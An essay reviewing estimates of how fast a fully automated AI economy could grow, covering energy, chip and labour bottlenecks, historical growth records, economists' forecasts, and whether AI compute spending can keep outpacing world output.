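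These times start when full automation is available, so they aren't a forecast for the years after the first AI that can do any office job. Binder argues that a few tasks that still needed people would slow growth little at first. If people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow about twentyfold before a shortage of workers limited it. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, thought Binder's analyses showed that an industrial explosion is possible but gave very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, because we can use input-output tables to estimate how fast robots could expand industry, but not to predict whether companies will develop such robots or governments will let them.

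### Could chip factories hold everything up?

One commenter on the series thought an industrial explosion could be quite fast but suspected that the most advanced chips would be the main bottleneck, because doubling their production every year with current technology could be very hard. Binder (djbinder on LessWrong) replied that chips make up only a small part of the capital the economy needs, even with pessimistic costs, and that if chip factories take a long time to build, the economy can start building more of them earlier. But he had not studied the industry in detail, and said the broad categories in his data might hide a bottleneck.

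The commenter wasn't persuaded that money could make up for the complexity of chipmaking, and suggested that the shortage might appear only after several doublings. This is a good objection to using spending as a guide, because a part can account for 0.1% of an economy's costs and still stop production if nobody can make more of it. A small industry is easy to expand in von Neumann's model, which has no specialist suppliers who need years to learn their trade. Binder also ignores order backlogs, reasoning that a long queue doesn't mean a machine takes long to build. That makes sense for steady growth, but backlogs could still slow the first few doublings.

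Chip factories nevertheless seem more likely to delay the expansion than to hold growth near today's rate. The most advanced lithography machines may be hard to produce quickly, but an economy could make more chips of older designs. If that made both computing and robots ten times as expensive, the economy would still grow at a rate of 0.46 a year in Binder's cost test, doubling every year and a half if construction delays are ignored. But Binder accepts that a thousandfold increase in computing costs could slow growth considerably until AI became more efficient.

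### How far could better methods raise the cap?

The rates so far come from factories designed for human workers. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the economy could grow faster if robots made better use of existing or older methods, with a von Neumann rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

Some of the gain comes from removing things that only people need, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. Binder is most confident about this part, which raises the rate to 0.88 if AI also shortens construction times. Managing average plants as well as the best ones adds a little more. Cheaper equipment that wears out sooner could add a lot. An economy that doubles every year grows about a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so it makes little sense to pay extra for the machine's last 25 years.

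Older production methods can also raise the growth rate. Binder calculates that the von Neumann rate of the American economy, with free labour, has more than halved since 1947. Companies spent those decades replacing expensive workers with machines, so each unit of output now needs more equipment. With cheap robot labour, a 1947 steel mill with many workers and few machines could be the better design. When Binder's model uses the best method from five different years for comparable goods, along with the other improvements, the rate reaches about 1.7 to 1.8. These figures depend on comparing goods across seventy years, so they are less certain than the results from a single table.

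Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, also expect the first doublings of a self-replicating robot population to take about a year, and growth to accelerate after that. They argue that the growth rate doubles if robots become twice as easy to make, so the acceleration depends on how many times production has to double before costs halve. That takes about three doublings for the economy as a whole, one to ten for chemicals and only 0.2 for computer chips, a famous exception. They think robots would need one to five.

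Suppose that robots need three doublings for each halving of costs. The first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the three after that take three months each. If this pattern continued, all the doublings would happen within six years, so this is singular growth until something stops it. If robots need five doublings for each halving, the total is ten years.

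I don't think learning curves are good evidence for this acceleration. They measure costs in money, and much of the past fall in costs came from using less human labour. The von Neumann rate depends on how much capital it takes to make more capital, and by Binder's calculation that amount rose while goods were getting cheaper. Engineers in a robot economy would have a strong reason to save capital rather than labour, and AI might be very good at it, but we can't infer from the historical curves how fast they would succeed. Davidson and Hadshar describe their paper as a rough research note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

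### Fruit flies and algae

Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the maximum speed. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build complex machines. Fruit flies have brains, and their populations can double within days in ideal conditions. Davidson and Hadshar therefore suggest that robots, or much smaller machines, might eventually double in days or weeks.

Fruit flies show that a complicated object with a brain can reproduce quickly, but they get their sugar and protein ready-made from fruit and yeast. In the two-good economy, that is like receiving steel without having to make it. A population of flies can double in days only if its food supply doubles too, and the growth rate would be much slower if it included the fruit trees. Flies also don't produce copper wire, chips or the other things an economy has to make, and as Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge, they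 may be too weak and simple to rebuild a modern economy.

Algae are a better example of self-replication because they grow from sunlight, carbon dioxide, water and minerals. The fastest double every couple of hours. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that they can't generate electricity, send energy over long distances or maintain a large, stable structure, so nothing like them could run an economy. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that replicators could multiply first and then switch to building more complex machines. That might give an economy a fast start, but the later machines would still have their own reproduction time.

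Small size may speed up growth even without biology. A commenter on Part 3 made a cruder estimate for a machine shop that copies itself, and argued that most industrial processes run five times as fast if everything is five times smaller. Smaller size, longer hours and less durable equipment together cut his estimated doubling time from about a year to about five weeks. Ovens and electric motors don't follow the scaling rule, and nobody has built such a shop. But the estimate starts from real machine tools, so it is somewhat more useful than a comparison with insects.

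### Energy sets a speed limit

Every machine takes energy to make, so an economy can't grow faster than its energy supply can reproduce itself. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 a day, it takes ten days to deliver enough energy to make another. The supply of panels can't grow faster than one tenth per day, so it doubles every seven days at best. This limit holds even if energy is the only scarce input.

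Binder calculates a payback time of about 1.6 years for today's solar technology, so the power sector alone would limit growth to 0.64 per year. Also counting the energy needed to build the factories and machines that make the solar equipment would lower the limit further. In his model of the present economy, with better use of existing methods, free energy would raise the von Neumann rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5. Machine tools and steel would then limit growth, just as machine-making limits growth in the two-good economy when steel is free.

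Binder then designs a solar power system that can reproduce quickly. Most of the material in today's panels helps them survive outdoors for decades. His version is a thin plastic film that rolls out across the ground and lasts one year. It uses perovskites, a promising group of light-absorbing materials that companies haven't yet deployed at scale. Iron-air batteries store energy for the night.

With power lines 1,000 kilometres long, the system generates as much energy as it took to build in about ten days, which would allow a growth rate of 35 per year. Including the factories that make the system cuts the rate to 20 per year, and including the wait for materials and construction cuts it to 16 per year, which means doubling every 16 days. Across four versions of the design, doubling takes between about ten days and a month, even if transport and other delays add up to twelve days at each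 step in the supply chain. Advanced nanotechnology would face many of the same constraints. Binder can't rule out energy production doubling every few days if nanotechnology could do everything locally, without moving goods or power over long distances.

The payback rule is solid, but the 16 days depend on a design that hasn't been built. A better design would raise the maximum growth rate. Binder also thinks vehicles, robots and chips could plausibly be harder to reproduce than the power supply, in which case the whole economy might grow much more slowly. His calculation makes it hard to argue that energy must keep doubling times above a year, but it doesn't show that a complete economy could double in weeks.

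Growth this fast would soon reach physical limits on Earth. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy the economy captures today. Using all of it would take between eleven and twelve doublings, or about 14 years at Binder's emergency rate of 0.59 and six months at one doubling every 16 days. Materials could run short earlier. At about 100 terawatts, five or six times present world power use, Binder's solar panels would need more caesium than known reserves contain, unless engineers found a design without it.

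Waste heat also limits how large the economy can get. Nearly all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat, and the Earth can radiate more heat into space only by getting warmer. An economy running on nuclear power would reach this limit sooner than one running on solar power, because nuclear power releases heat that the planet wouldn't otherwise have received. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway.

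Forethought estimates that solar power in space could provide another billionfold increase. But transport would eventually limit the growth rate, whatever the technology. If an economy expands in every direction at close to the speed of light, the volume it can reach grows with the cube of time. After a century, that volume grows by only about 3% a year, and the rate keeps falling.

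## What does the record of economic growth say about a limit?

Binder's calculations suggest that a fully automated economy could double in a year or two, but no real economy has grown that fast. The world's growth rate has risen enormously over thousands of years, yet in the richest countries it has hardly changed for 150 years. People who expect explosive growth usually start from the long-term rise, while skeptics start from the recent stability.

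### Ten thousand years of acceleration

World output first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3% around 1400 and faster than 3% shortly after 1900. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, takes these figures from his colleague David Roodman, who fitted a curve to estimates going back to 10,000 BCE. The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took more than six thousand years, and the second about five hundred. If the curve continued, output would become infinite by 2047.

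Growth has already fallen well behind that curve. On a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before that date. A rate of 0.3% in 1400, with 647 years left, implies about 9% in 2026, with 21 years left. The world economy is growing at about a third of that rate.

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer gave the usual explanation for the long acceleration. Before industrialisation, better technology let the land feed more people, and more people had more ideas, which improved technology further. Kremer found support for this in regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. The regions that started with more people had developed better technology by the time contact resumed.

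Davidson argues that this loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. More output no longer led to more people, so growth stopped accelerating. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, a period that included the arrival of electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the computer.

Hanson divides the same history into eras of steady growth separated by jumps to a faster rate. In his account, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, about every thousand years under farming and about every 15 years under industry. Unlike the growth rate on Roodman's curve, which never settles, the rate in Hanson's series settles after each jump and holds until the next one.

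The ancient data are too poor to decide between these accounts. Estimates of output before the nineteenth century rest largely on guesses about population and the assumption that most people lived near subsistence. The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, nevertheless thinks that growth certainly accelerated a great deal. American income per person is now about 100 times the minimum needed to survive. At 2% a year, a hundredfold rise takes about 230 years, so if income had grown that fast for much longer, people at the start would have been too poor to live. Growth must therefore have been slower in the past, but it may have risen gradually over millennia or stayed near zero and then jumped, and only a gradual rise would support Roodman's curve.

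The fastest sustained growth of whole countries has come from catching up with richer ones. Japan's economy grew by about 9% a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, and China's by about 10% a year for three decades after 1978, doubling every seven or eight years. Both slowed as they approached the technological frontier. Since both countries could import their methods from abroad, their record suggests how fast an economy can build factories and train people to run them, but it is a poor guide to an economy whose factories need no people.

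### More researchers, the same growth

Inventors' share of the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 while productivity growth lagged, according to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues concluded in 2020 that ideas were getting harder to find in every field they examined. In their best-known example, keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

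One reading is that technology is running into a limit, because each further gain takes more work than the last. If so, AI researchers would use up the remaining easy ideas sooner and face the same increasing difficulty.

The other reading, which follows from Jones's equation for research, is that growth has been steady because researchers were scarce and their number could rise only as fast as population and education allowed. If companies could manufacture researchers and the supply grew ten times as fast, technology would improve ten times as fast, even though ideas kept getting harder to find.

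*Explosive growth from AI automation*, by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, adds that this theory accounts for the fastest long-run growth on record. Under the theory, output should grow roughly as fast as population, and human populations have not grown much faster than about 3% a year. On this view, the maximum rate of growth in the past was set by how fast people have children.

Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate whether growth could accelerate despite the falling productivity of research. The figures from Bloom and colleagues imply a return to research of about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole, far below the 1 at which research alone could sustain acceleration. But more machines also raise output. The return to capital is the percentage rise in output from 1% more machines. If machines do all the work, growth accelerates when this return plus the return to research exceeds 1. Doubling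 the machines might double output, which would make the return to capital 1 and the sum 1.32. The sum would still exceed 1 if scarce land and minerals meant that doubling the machines raised output by only 65%.

They also consider an economy in which technology never improves. It could still grow by more than 30% a year if AI workers were cheap enough. They estimate that the hardware to match an average American worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, growing this fast would require saving a little over 20% of output, which Western countries have done in the past. The $15,000 figure assumes software as efficient as the human brain and depends on Carlsmith's very uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power.

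Both results require AI that can replace people throughout the economy. Trammell and Korinek find that automating research alone would speed up the transformation but might not be enough to cause it. So the evidence on ideas doesn't show that growth has a cap, or that a few million artificial researchers would cause explosive growth across the economy.

### The slowest tasks set the pace

Many economists expect modest growth even if AI becomes extremely good at most things. Their argument goes back to William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast-rising productivity often shrink as a share of the economy. Agriculture used to be about half of American output and is now a couple of percent. Benjamin Jones mentions a farmer in Illinois who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours in 2018 with a single combine. Productivity gains like this made corn cheap, but people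 didn't want enough extra corn to make the whole economy much larger.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies the same reasoning to AI, suggesting that growth may depend on tasks that are essential but hard to improve. Charles Jones calls these tasks "weak links". *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) quotes his remark that the computer on your desk is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but you are not 100 million times more productive.

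Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a formula. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

[1/(1−s)]^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1.

With σ at 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the multiplier is 1/(1−s). The economy then behaves like a journey in which only the flight gets faster, so the time spent getting to and from the airport limits your average speed. If the flight takes half of your travelling time and becomes instantaneous, your average speed doubles. If it takes 90%, your average speed rises tenfold.

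| Share of costs with infinite productivity | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100% | no bound | no bound | no bound | no bound |

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3 and put cognitive work at a third of the economy. On those figures, automating all cognitive work with infinite productivity would raise output by less than a fifth.

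The result is very sensitive to σ. Benjamin Jones told Davidson that infinite productivity in half of all tasks would raise income by only 50%, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.37. Davidson replied that output would quadruple if σ were two thirds, a standard value. That is still a one-time gain, but it would allow more than five years of growth at 30% a year.

Jones and Tonetti cite two kinds of evidence that σ is low. Most estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labour are below 1, at about 0.3 to 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that σ must be lower still because those estimates include the effect of automating more tasks. The share of American income that goes to the owners of computers has also fallen, from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power has increased greatly. We would expect this if computers complement other inputs. But both observations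 come from a period when computers could take over only some kinds of work, and using them in the formula means extrapolating to machines with infinite productivity.

The formula also doesn't account for workers changing jobs. If σ is 0.5 and AI takes over 90% of tasks, the people who used to do them could move to the other 10%. With ten times as many people on each remaining task, output could rise a hundredfold instead of tenfold, as in Tadepalli's limit on research capacity. The true figure would probably lie between the two for many years, since it takes time to retrain a programmer as an electrician.

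### What happens as the last tasks disappear?

In the bottom row of the table, no slow task remains, so the bound disappears and growth depends on how fast machines can make more machines. In the rows above it, the unautomated tasks limit how large the economy can get until more of them are automated, so they limit the growth rate only if automation is slow.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and AI takes over tasks that account for half of all costs, performing them with infinite productivity. Output would double, which adds about 2.3% a year to growth if the change takes 30 years and about 15% a year if it takes five. To sustain 30% annual growth this way, the share of work that still needs people would have to fall by about 23% each year.

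That share has been falling much more slowly. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people did 67% of tasks in the American private sector in 1950 and 19% in 2023, a decline of a little under 2% a year. They got these figures by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks firms had automated, and call this a "heroic measurement". The numbers are rough, but an error of a few points wouldn't close the gap between 2% and 23%.

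They also simulate a future in which automation produces ideas and those ideas allow more automation. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In slides from May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) shows growth reaching 13% by about 2040 in a similar fast case.

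The slow case shows how little we can learn from the historical record. Jones and Tonetti fit the model to data since 1950 and try three assumptions about the last tasks. If AI eventually takes over every task, growth explodes. If people must always do 3% of them, growth rises for a time and then falls to about 0.5% a year, the pace at which people themselves improve. If the human share keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero, growth keeps rising slowly. The three paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so a long period of steady growth is consistent with either a very low long-run rate or an explosion.

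Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of this model but disputes the pace of automation. It argues that the elasticity between tasks no longer matters once the weak links aren't human labour. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general physical work as well as people by around 2030, and the economy to grow by at least 30% a year by 2040. The argument about elasticity is right even if those dates are far too early. He expects other weak links to remain, such as energy, whose payback time might impose a real cap on growth.

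The best explanation for steady growth of 2% or 3% is therefore that people have had to do part of the work and their number has grown slowly, not that growth has reached its maximum. The record gives good reason to expect modest growth while essential work still needs people. But it includes no economy where essential work no longer needs them, so we can't use it to determine what the maximum growth rate would be then, or whether there would be one.

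### Would companies and governments allow it?

Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. He also considers stagnation plausible, because slower population growth would slow growth in the number of researchers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* reports that he tentatively gives explosive growth a 30% chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

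Benjamin Jones thinks 30% growth is very unlikely. He objects to the argument that because growth rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, another tenfold rise is plausible. The ratio depends on the ancient growth rate, which is poorly known. If that rate was close to zero, the same reasoning would support almost any future rate. He sees good evidence only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson accepts part of this, but suggests using only earlier rates that lasted for several doublings of the world economy. That rules out the most absurd ratios, but the size of the next jump is still a guess.

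Benjamin Jones's practical objections are stronger. An economy that doubles its productivity every two and a half years has to replace most of its equipment very quickly. Airlines and pilots would try to stop a technology that made them obsolete, and governments already struggle to help workers through ordinary rates of change. More machines don't always help. A city with twice as many self-driving cars may just have worse traffic. An AI physicist who needs a larger particle collider also has to wait for someone to build it.

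Davidson replies that output could rise a long way without new infrastructure. World income averages about $10,000 per person, and some people consume $1 million worth of goods and services a year. If AI raised everyone to that standard of living over 18 years, income would grow about 30% a year. He also thinks AI could provide expert medical, legal and technical advice over existing networks. Jones answers that most countries fail to use existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and that he has seen no argument for how AI would fix these problems. But Jones finds a decade of 30% growth more plausible than a century of it.

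Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine arguments against explosive growth and put the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at about even. They take regulation seriously, since governments could restrict both the development and the use of AI. But the restrictions would have to hold across the world for a long time, while training gets cheaper and the rewards for abandoning them grow. Davidson similarly argues that if a single region allowed full automation, either others would copy it or its economy would come to dominate world output. A worldwide restriction could hold growth down for as long as governments enforced it, but a restriction in one country would lower only that country's growth rate.

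Other objections appeal to scarce land, energy or raw materials. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who make these arguments rarely estimate how much growth the scarcity would permit. Binder later made some of these estimates, and they allow for growth far above today's.

### What do economists expect?

From October 2025 to February 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 leading economists, along with AI specialists, people with a record of accurate forecasting and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, somewhat above most official forecasts.

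The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* also covers a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as a person could. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. Their median forecast for growth in 2050 under it was only 3.5%, with an 80% range of 1.0% to 7.0%. Even the top of that range is well below the 13% growth that Charles Jones's fast case reaches in 2040.

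Their explanations include slow adoption, shortages of chips and electricity, an ageing population and the decades that passed before electrification raised productivity. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10%, because none ever has. That record is weak evidence about a world where machines can do most jobs, because such a world has no precedent. The experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive, so better AI alone may not settle the dispute.

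The economists were asked to forecast the growth rate America will reach, not the maximum it could reach. Their forecasts are also of measured GDP. Trammell (2025) points out that real GDP growth is an average of the growth in each good, weighted by its share of spending. If computing doubles every year and accounts for 4% of spending, it adds four percentage points to growth. If its price then falls so far that it accounts for only 1%, the same doubling adds one point. Productive capacity could therefore accelerate while measured growth slowed, and a country could quickly multiply its stock of chips, robots or weapons with little sign of it in the national accounts.

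## Can AI computing keep growing faster than the economy that pays for it?

The computing power of the world's AI chips has more than tripled each year since 2022, while world output has grown by about 3% a year. This gap can continue as long as chips take up a small part of the world's spending. But buyers pay for chips out of what the economy produces, so spending on them can't outgrow the economy forever.

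### How fast is AI computing growing?

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute (the number of calculations used to train a frontier language model) has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Most of this growth comes from higher spending. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, while the chip performance a dollar buys has risen about 1.5-fold a year, and the two multiply to roughly five.

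*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that American spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% in both 2024 and 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks capital spending (buildings and equipment) by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. In October the four firms expected to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025.

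| Quantity | Yearly growth | Doubling time | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier models | 5× | 5 months | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of all AI chips | 3.3× | 7 months | 2022 to January 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3× | 7 months | August 2024 to June 2026 | Epoch AI |
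| Power capacity of OpenAI's data centres | 3× | 8 months | 2024 and 2025 | Epoch AI |
| US spending on AI computing | over 2.4× | under 10 months | 2024 and 2025 | Korinek and McKelvey |
| Capital spending of the four firms | 1.8× | 14 months | 2025 to 2026 (planned) | Fitzgerald |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5× | 1.7 years | since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.5× to 10× | 4 to 20 months | estimates from 2024 to 2026 | Cunningham and colleagues |

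Growth in chip sales has slowed. The total computing power of chips sold rose about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that pace, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate, so the 3.3 in the table is probably already too high. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

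Training compute can outgrow the stock of chips only if the largest training runs use a growing share of the stock or last longer. Suppose the largest run uses 1% of the world's AI computing power and grows fivefold a year while the stock grows 2.5-fold. After about six and a half years, the largest run would need every AI chip in the world. A speaker in Epoch AI's discussion of AI in 2040 expected the growth of training compute to fall below fivefold a year within about two years and doubted that it was still that fast.

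Better algorithms let the same chips do more. "Effective compute" accounts for this by multiplying computing power by algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which the computing needed for a given result has fallen. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute as its single measure of AI capability. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, equivalent to a continuous growth rate of 2.7 per year.

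The threefold figure is very uncertain because researchers usually can't observe algorithmic progress directly. Instead, they credit algorithms with whatever improvement the extra computing power doesn't explain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. Given the range of estimates in the table, effective compute could be growing anywhere from 7.5-fold to 50-fold a year.

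Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American AI output, adjusted for quality, grew more than 21-fold a year, while raw computing capacity more than tripled. Better AI accounts for most of the difference. They base the quality adjustment partly on how fast the price of a fixed level of performance falls. Epoch AI finds that this price has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Quality-adjusted output can therefore grow much faster than the number of chips.

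### When would spending equal world output?

In the spring of 2026, the four firms planned to spend about $725 billion that year, 77% more than in 2025. The midpoint of their October forecasts is $730 billion, so the growth rate has barely changed. World output is roughly $125 trillion a year, or 171 times as much. At 77% a year, spending would catch up in

ln(171) / ln(1.77) ≈ 9 years

A 10% error in world output would change this by only about two months. The economy will grow in the meantime, but not nearly fast enough to change the conclusion. The next table continues the 77% annual growth from $730 billion. In one case, world output grows by 5% a year in current dollars, which is close to normal. In the other, it grows by 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth.

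| Year | Spending by the four firms | Share of output growing 5% a year | Share of output growing 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 2030 | $7.2 trillion | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| 2032 | $22 trillion | 13% | 3.7% |
| 2034 | $70 trillion | 38% | 6.9% |
| 2036 | $220 trillion | 108% | 13% |

The trend would end well before 2036. The world invests roughly a quarter of its output in everything from housing to railways, and in the 5% case the four firms alone would need that much by about 2033. Explosive growth would delay this by about five years.

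Forecasts for 2027 already imply slower growth. Bank of America thinks the largest data-centre companies could spend up to $1.16 trillion that year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. That is 59% more than the four firms expect to spend in 2026, and growth would be lower if the bank's figure covers more companies. But other companies are also increasing their investment. SpaceX plans to raise its own from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

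Investors might be right to expect AI to enlarge the economy. An NBER working paper co-written by Jonathan Wachter finds that productivity would have to rise about 2.7-fold in the near term for the latest investments to break even. Investors would need to believe in a rise that large, and they may be wrong. Even if they are right, an economy 2.7 times as large would allow spending to grow at 77% a year for less than two extra years.

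### What can still grow when the budget share stops rising?

Once the share of world output spent on AI stops rising, spending on computing can grow only as fast as output. Computing power can still grow faster, because chip performance per dollar improves every year. Its growth rate is then the growth rate of output plus that of chip performance per dollar. Better algorithms increase effective compute further.

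The table assumes that chip performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49-fold a year. It also assumes that the return to research is about 1 and that experiments are the main input to research, so algorithms improve as fast as computing power grows.

| Growth of world output | Yearly growth of computing power | Yearly growth of effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5× | 2.4× |
| 30% | 1.9× | 3.8× |
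| 100% | 3.0× | 8.9× |

If output kept growing at today's 3% a year, computing power would go from more than tripling each year to growing about 1.5-fold. If the economy doubled every year, as Binder thinks a fully automated one might, the stock of chips could triple every year without taking a larger share of output. So AI computing can keep its recent pace for long only if it makes the economy grow much faster.

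The figures for a slow economy may be too high. Chip companies have kept improving their products by spending more and more on research, and they might not be able to afford this if their sales grew by only 3% a year. Hans Gundlach's findings also suggest that some algorithms help only when computing power keeps growing.

The figures could also be too low. If AI researchers can make progress without more experiments, algorithms might improve at an accelerating rate on a fixed stock of chips. A limited budget would then hold back hardware without capping the growth of software.

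Whitfill and colleagues estimate how slower growth in computing power would affect AI progress, as measured by METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete half the time. It doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and the computing power OpenAI used for research and development grew at nearly the same rate. In their model, time horizon depends only on effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, and algorithms improve only through experiments, which themselves require computing power. Halving the growth rate of computing power therefore halves the growth rate of time horizons. If human researchers also contribute and their number keeps growing as before, time-horizon growth still falls by about 45%.

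They tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but use the same algorithms. Time horizons rose with compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, although the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. They don't consider evidence from only two families decisive.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's forecast from 2025, in which the growth of its computing slows from about 2028. AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If it must succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. A spending limit would affect the model in the same way, although OpenAI's forecast isn't based on world output. Cunningham and colleagues call such a limit "running out of GDP", a phrase from forthcoming work by the economist Basil Halperin. The model also rules out an acceleration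 driven by AI researchers alone, so it can't be used to predict whether one will happen.

### Chips, buildings and money

Spending could slow long before it reaches the limits of world output. According to *Measured from the feed* (2026), the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic chip production. AI companies could in principle get eight times as many logic chips by outbidding makers of phones and other devices. Outbidding everyone else for packaging and memory would get them only about 11% more, so further growth requires new factories, which take years to build.

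Data centres also take time to build, about two years for a gigawatt-scale site, Epoch AI estimates. The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. If the computing power of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would reach the equivalent of about 6 million H100s by January 2028. Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to be more than twice the size of Colossus 2, should have 3.7 million by then. Another company may build something larger, but the known plans imply slower growth.

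AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Each large site needs a grid connection and the consent of the people who live nearby. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. Cancellations over three years came to $85 billion, about 12% of what the four firms expect to spend in 2026 alone, so opposition has been a modest obstacle to date.

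Money may be the more immediate problem. Over the first nine months of 2026, the four firms' capital spending rose 93% to $497 billion, while their operating cash flow rose only 24% to $498 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. They have nearly reached the limit of what they can fund themselves. If they relied on that cash alone and it kept growing at the same pace, their spending could grow by only 24% a year.

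The four firms can raise money from outside. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and that Meta is considering raising $95 billion. But the four firms lost $900 billion in market value after publishing their third-quarter results, partly because investors doubted that the spending would pay off. In the same quarter, Google's cloud revenue more than doubled and Amazon's rose 39%, so customers are buying much of the new capacity.

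Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors would probably finance a thousandfold expansion in steps of about tenfold, waiting after each step to see whether it paid off. Longer construction times at each step would slow the expansion. If returns are disappointing, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expects growth in training compute to slow substantially, making further progress depend more on algorithms. These shortages all affect the attained rate of growth, and new factories or better financial results could relieve them.

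### Has AI made AI progress faster?

If AI were speeding up its own development, capability should be rising faster than before. Epoch AI's capability index began rising faster in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability. But the rise has been roughly linear since the change, so the index doesn't show progress still accelerating.

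The higher slope can be explained without AI systems speeding up research. Under the relationship that Cunningham and colleagues use, a gain of 14 points takes about 8.6 times as much effective compute. Fivefold growth in training compute and a 1.7-fold improvement in algorithms would be enough. This is only a rough check, because the same relationship predicts more than 10 points a year from fivefold growth in training compute alone, and the older kind of model gained only 6. An error of that size could easily hide a modest acceleration caused by AI.

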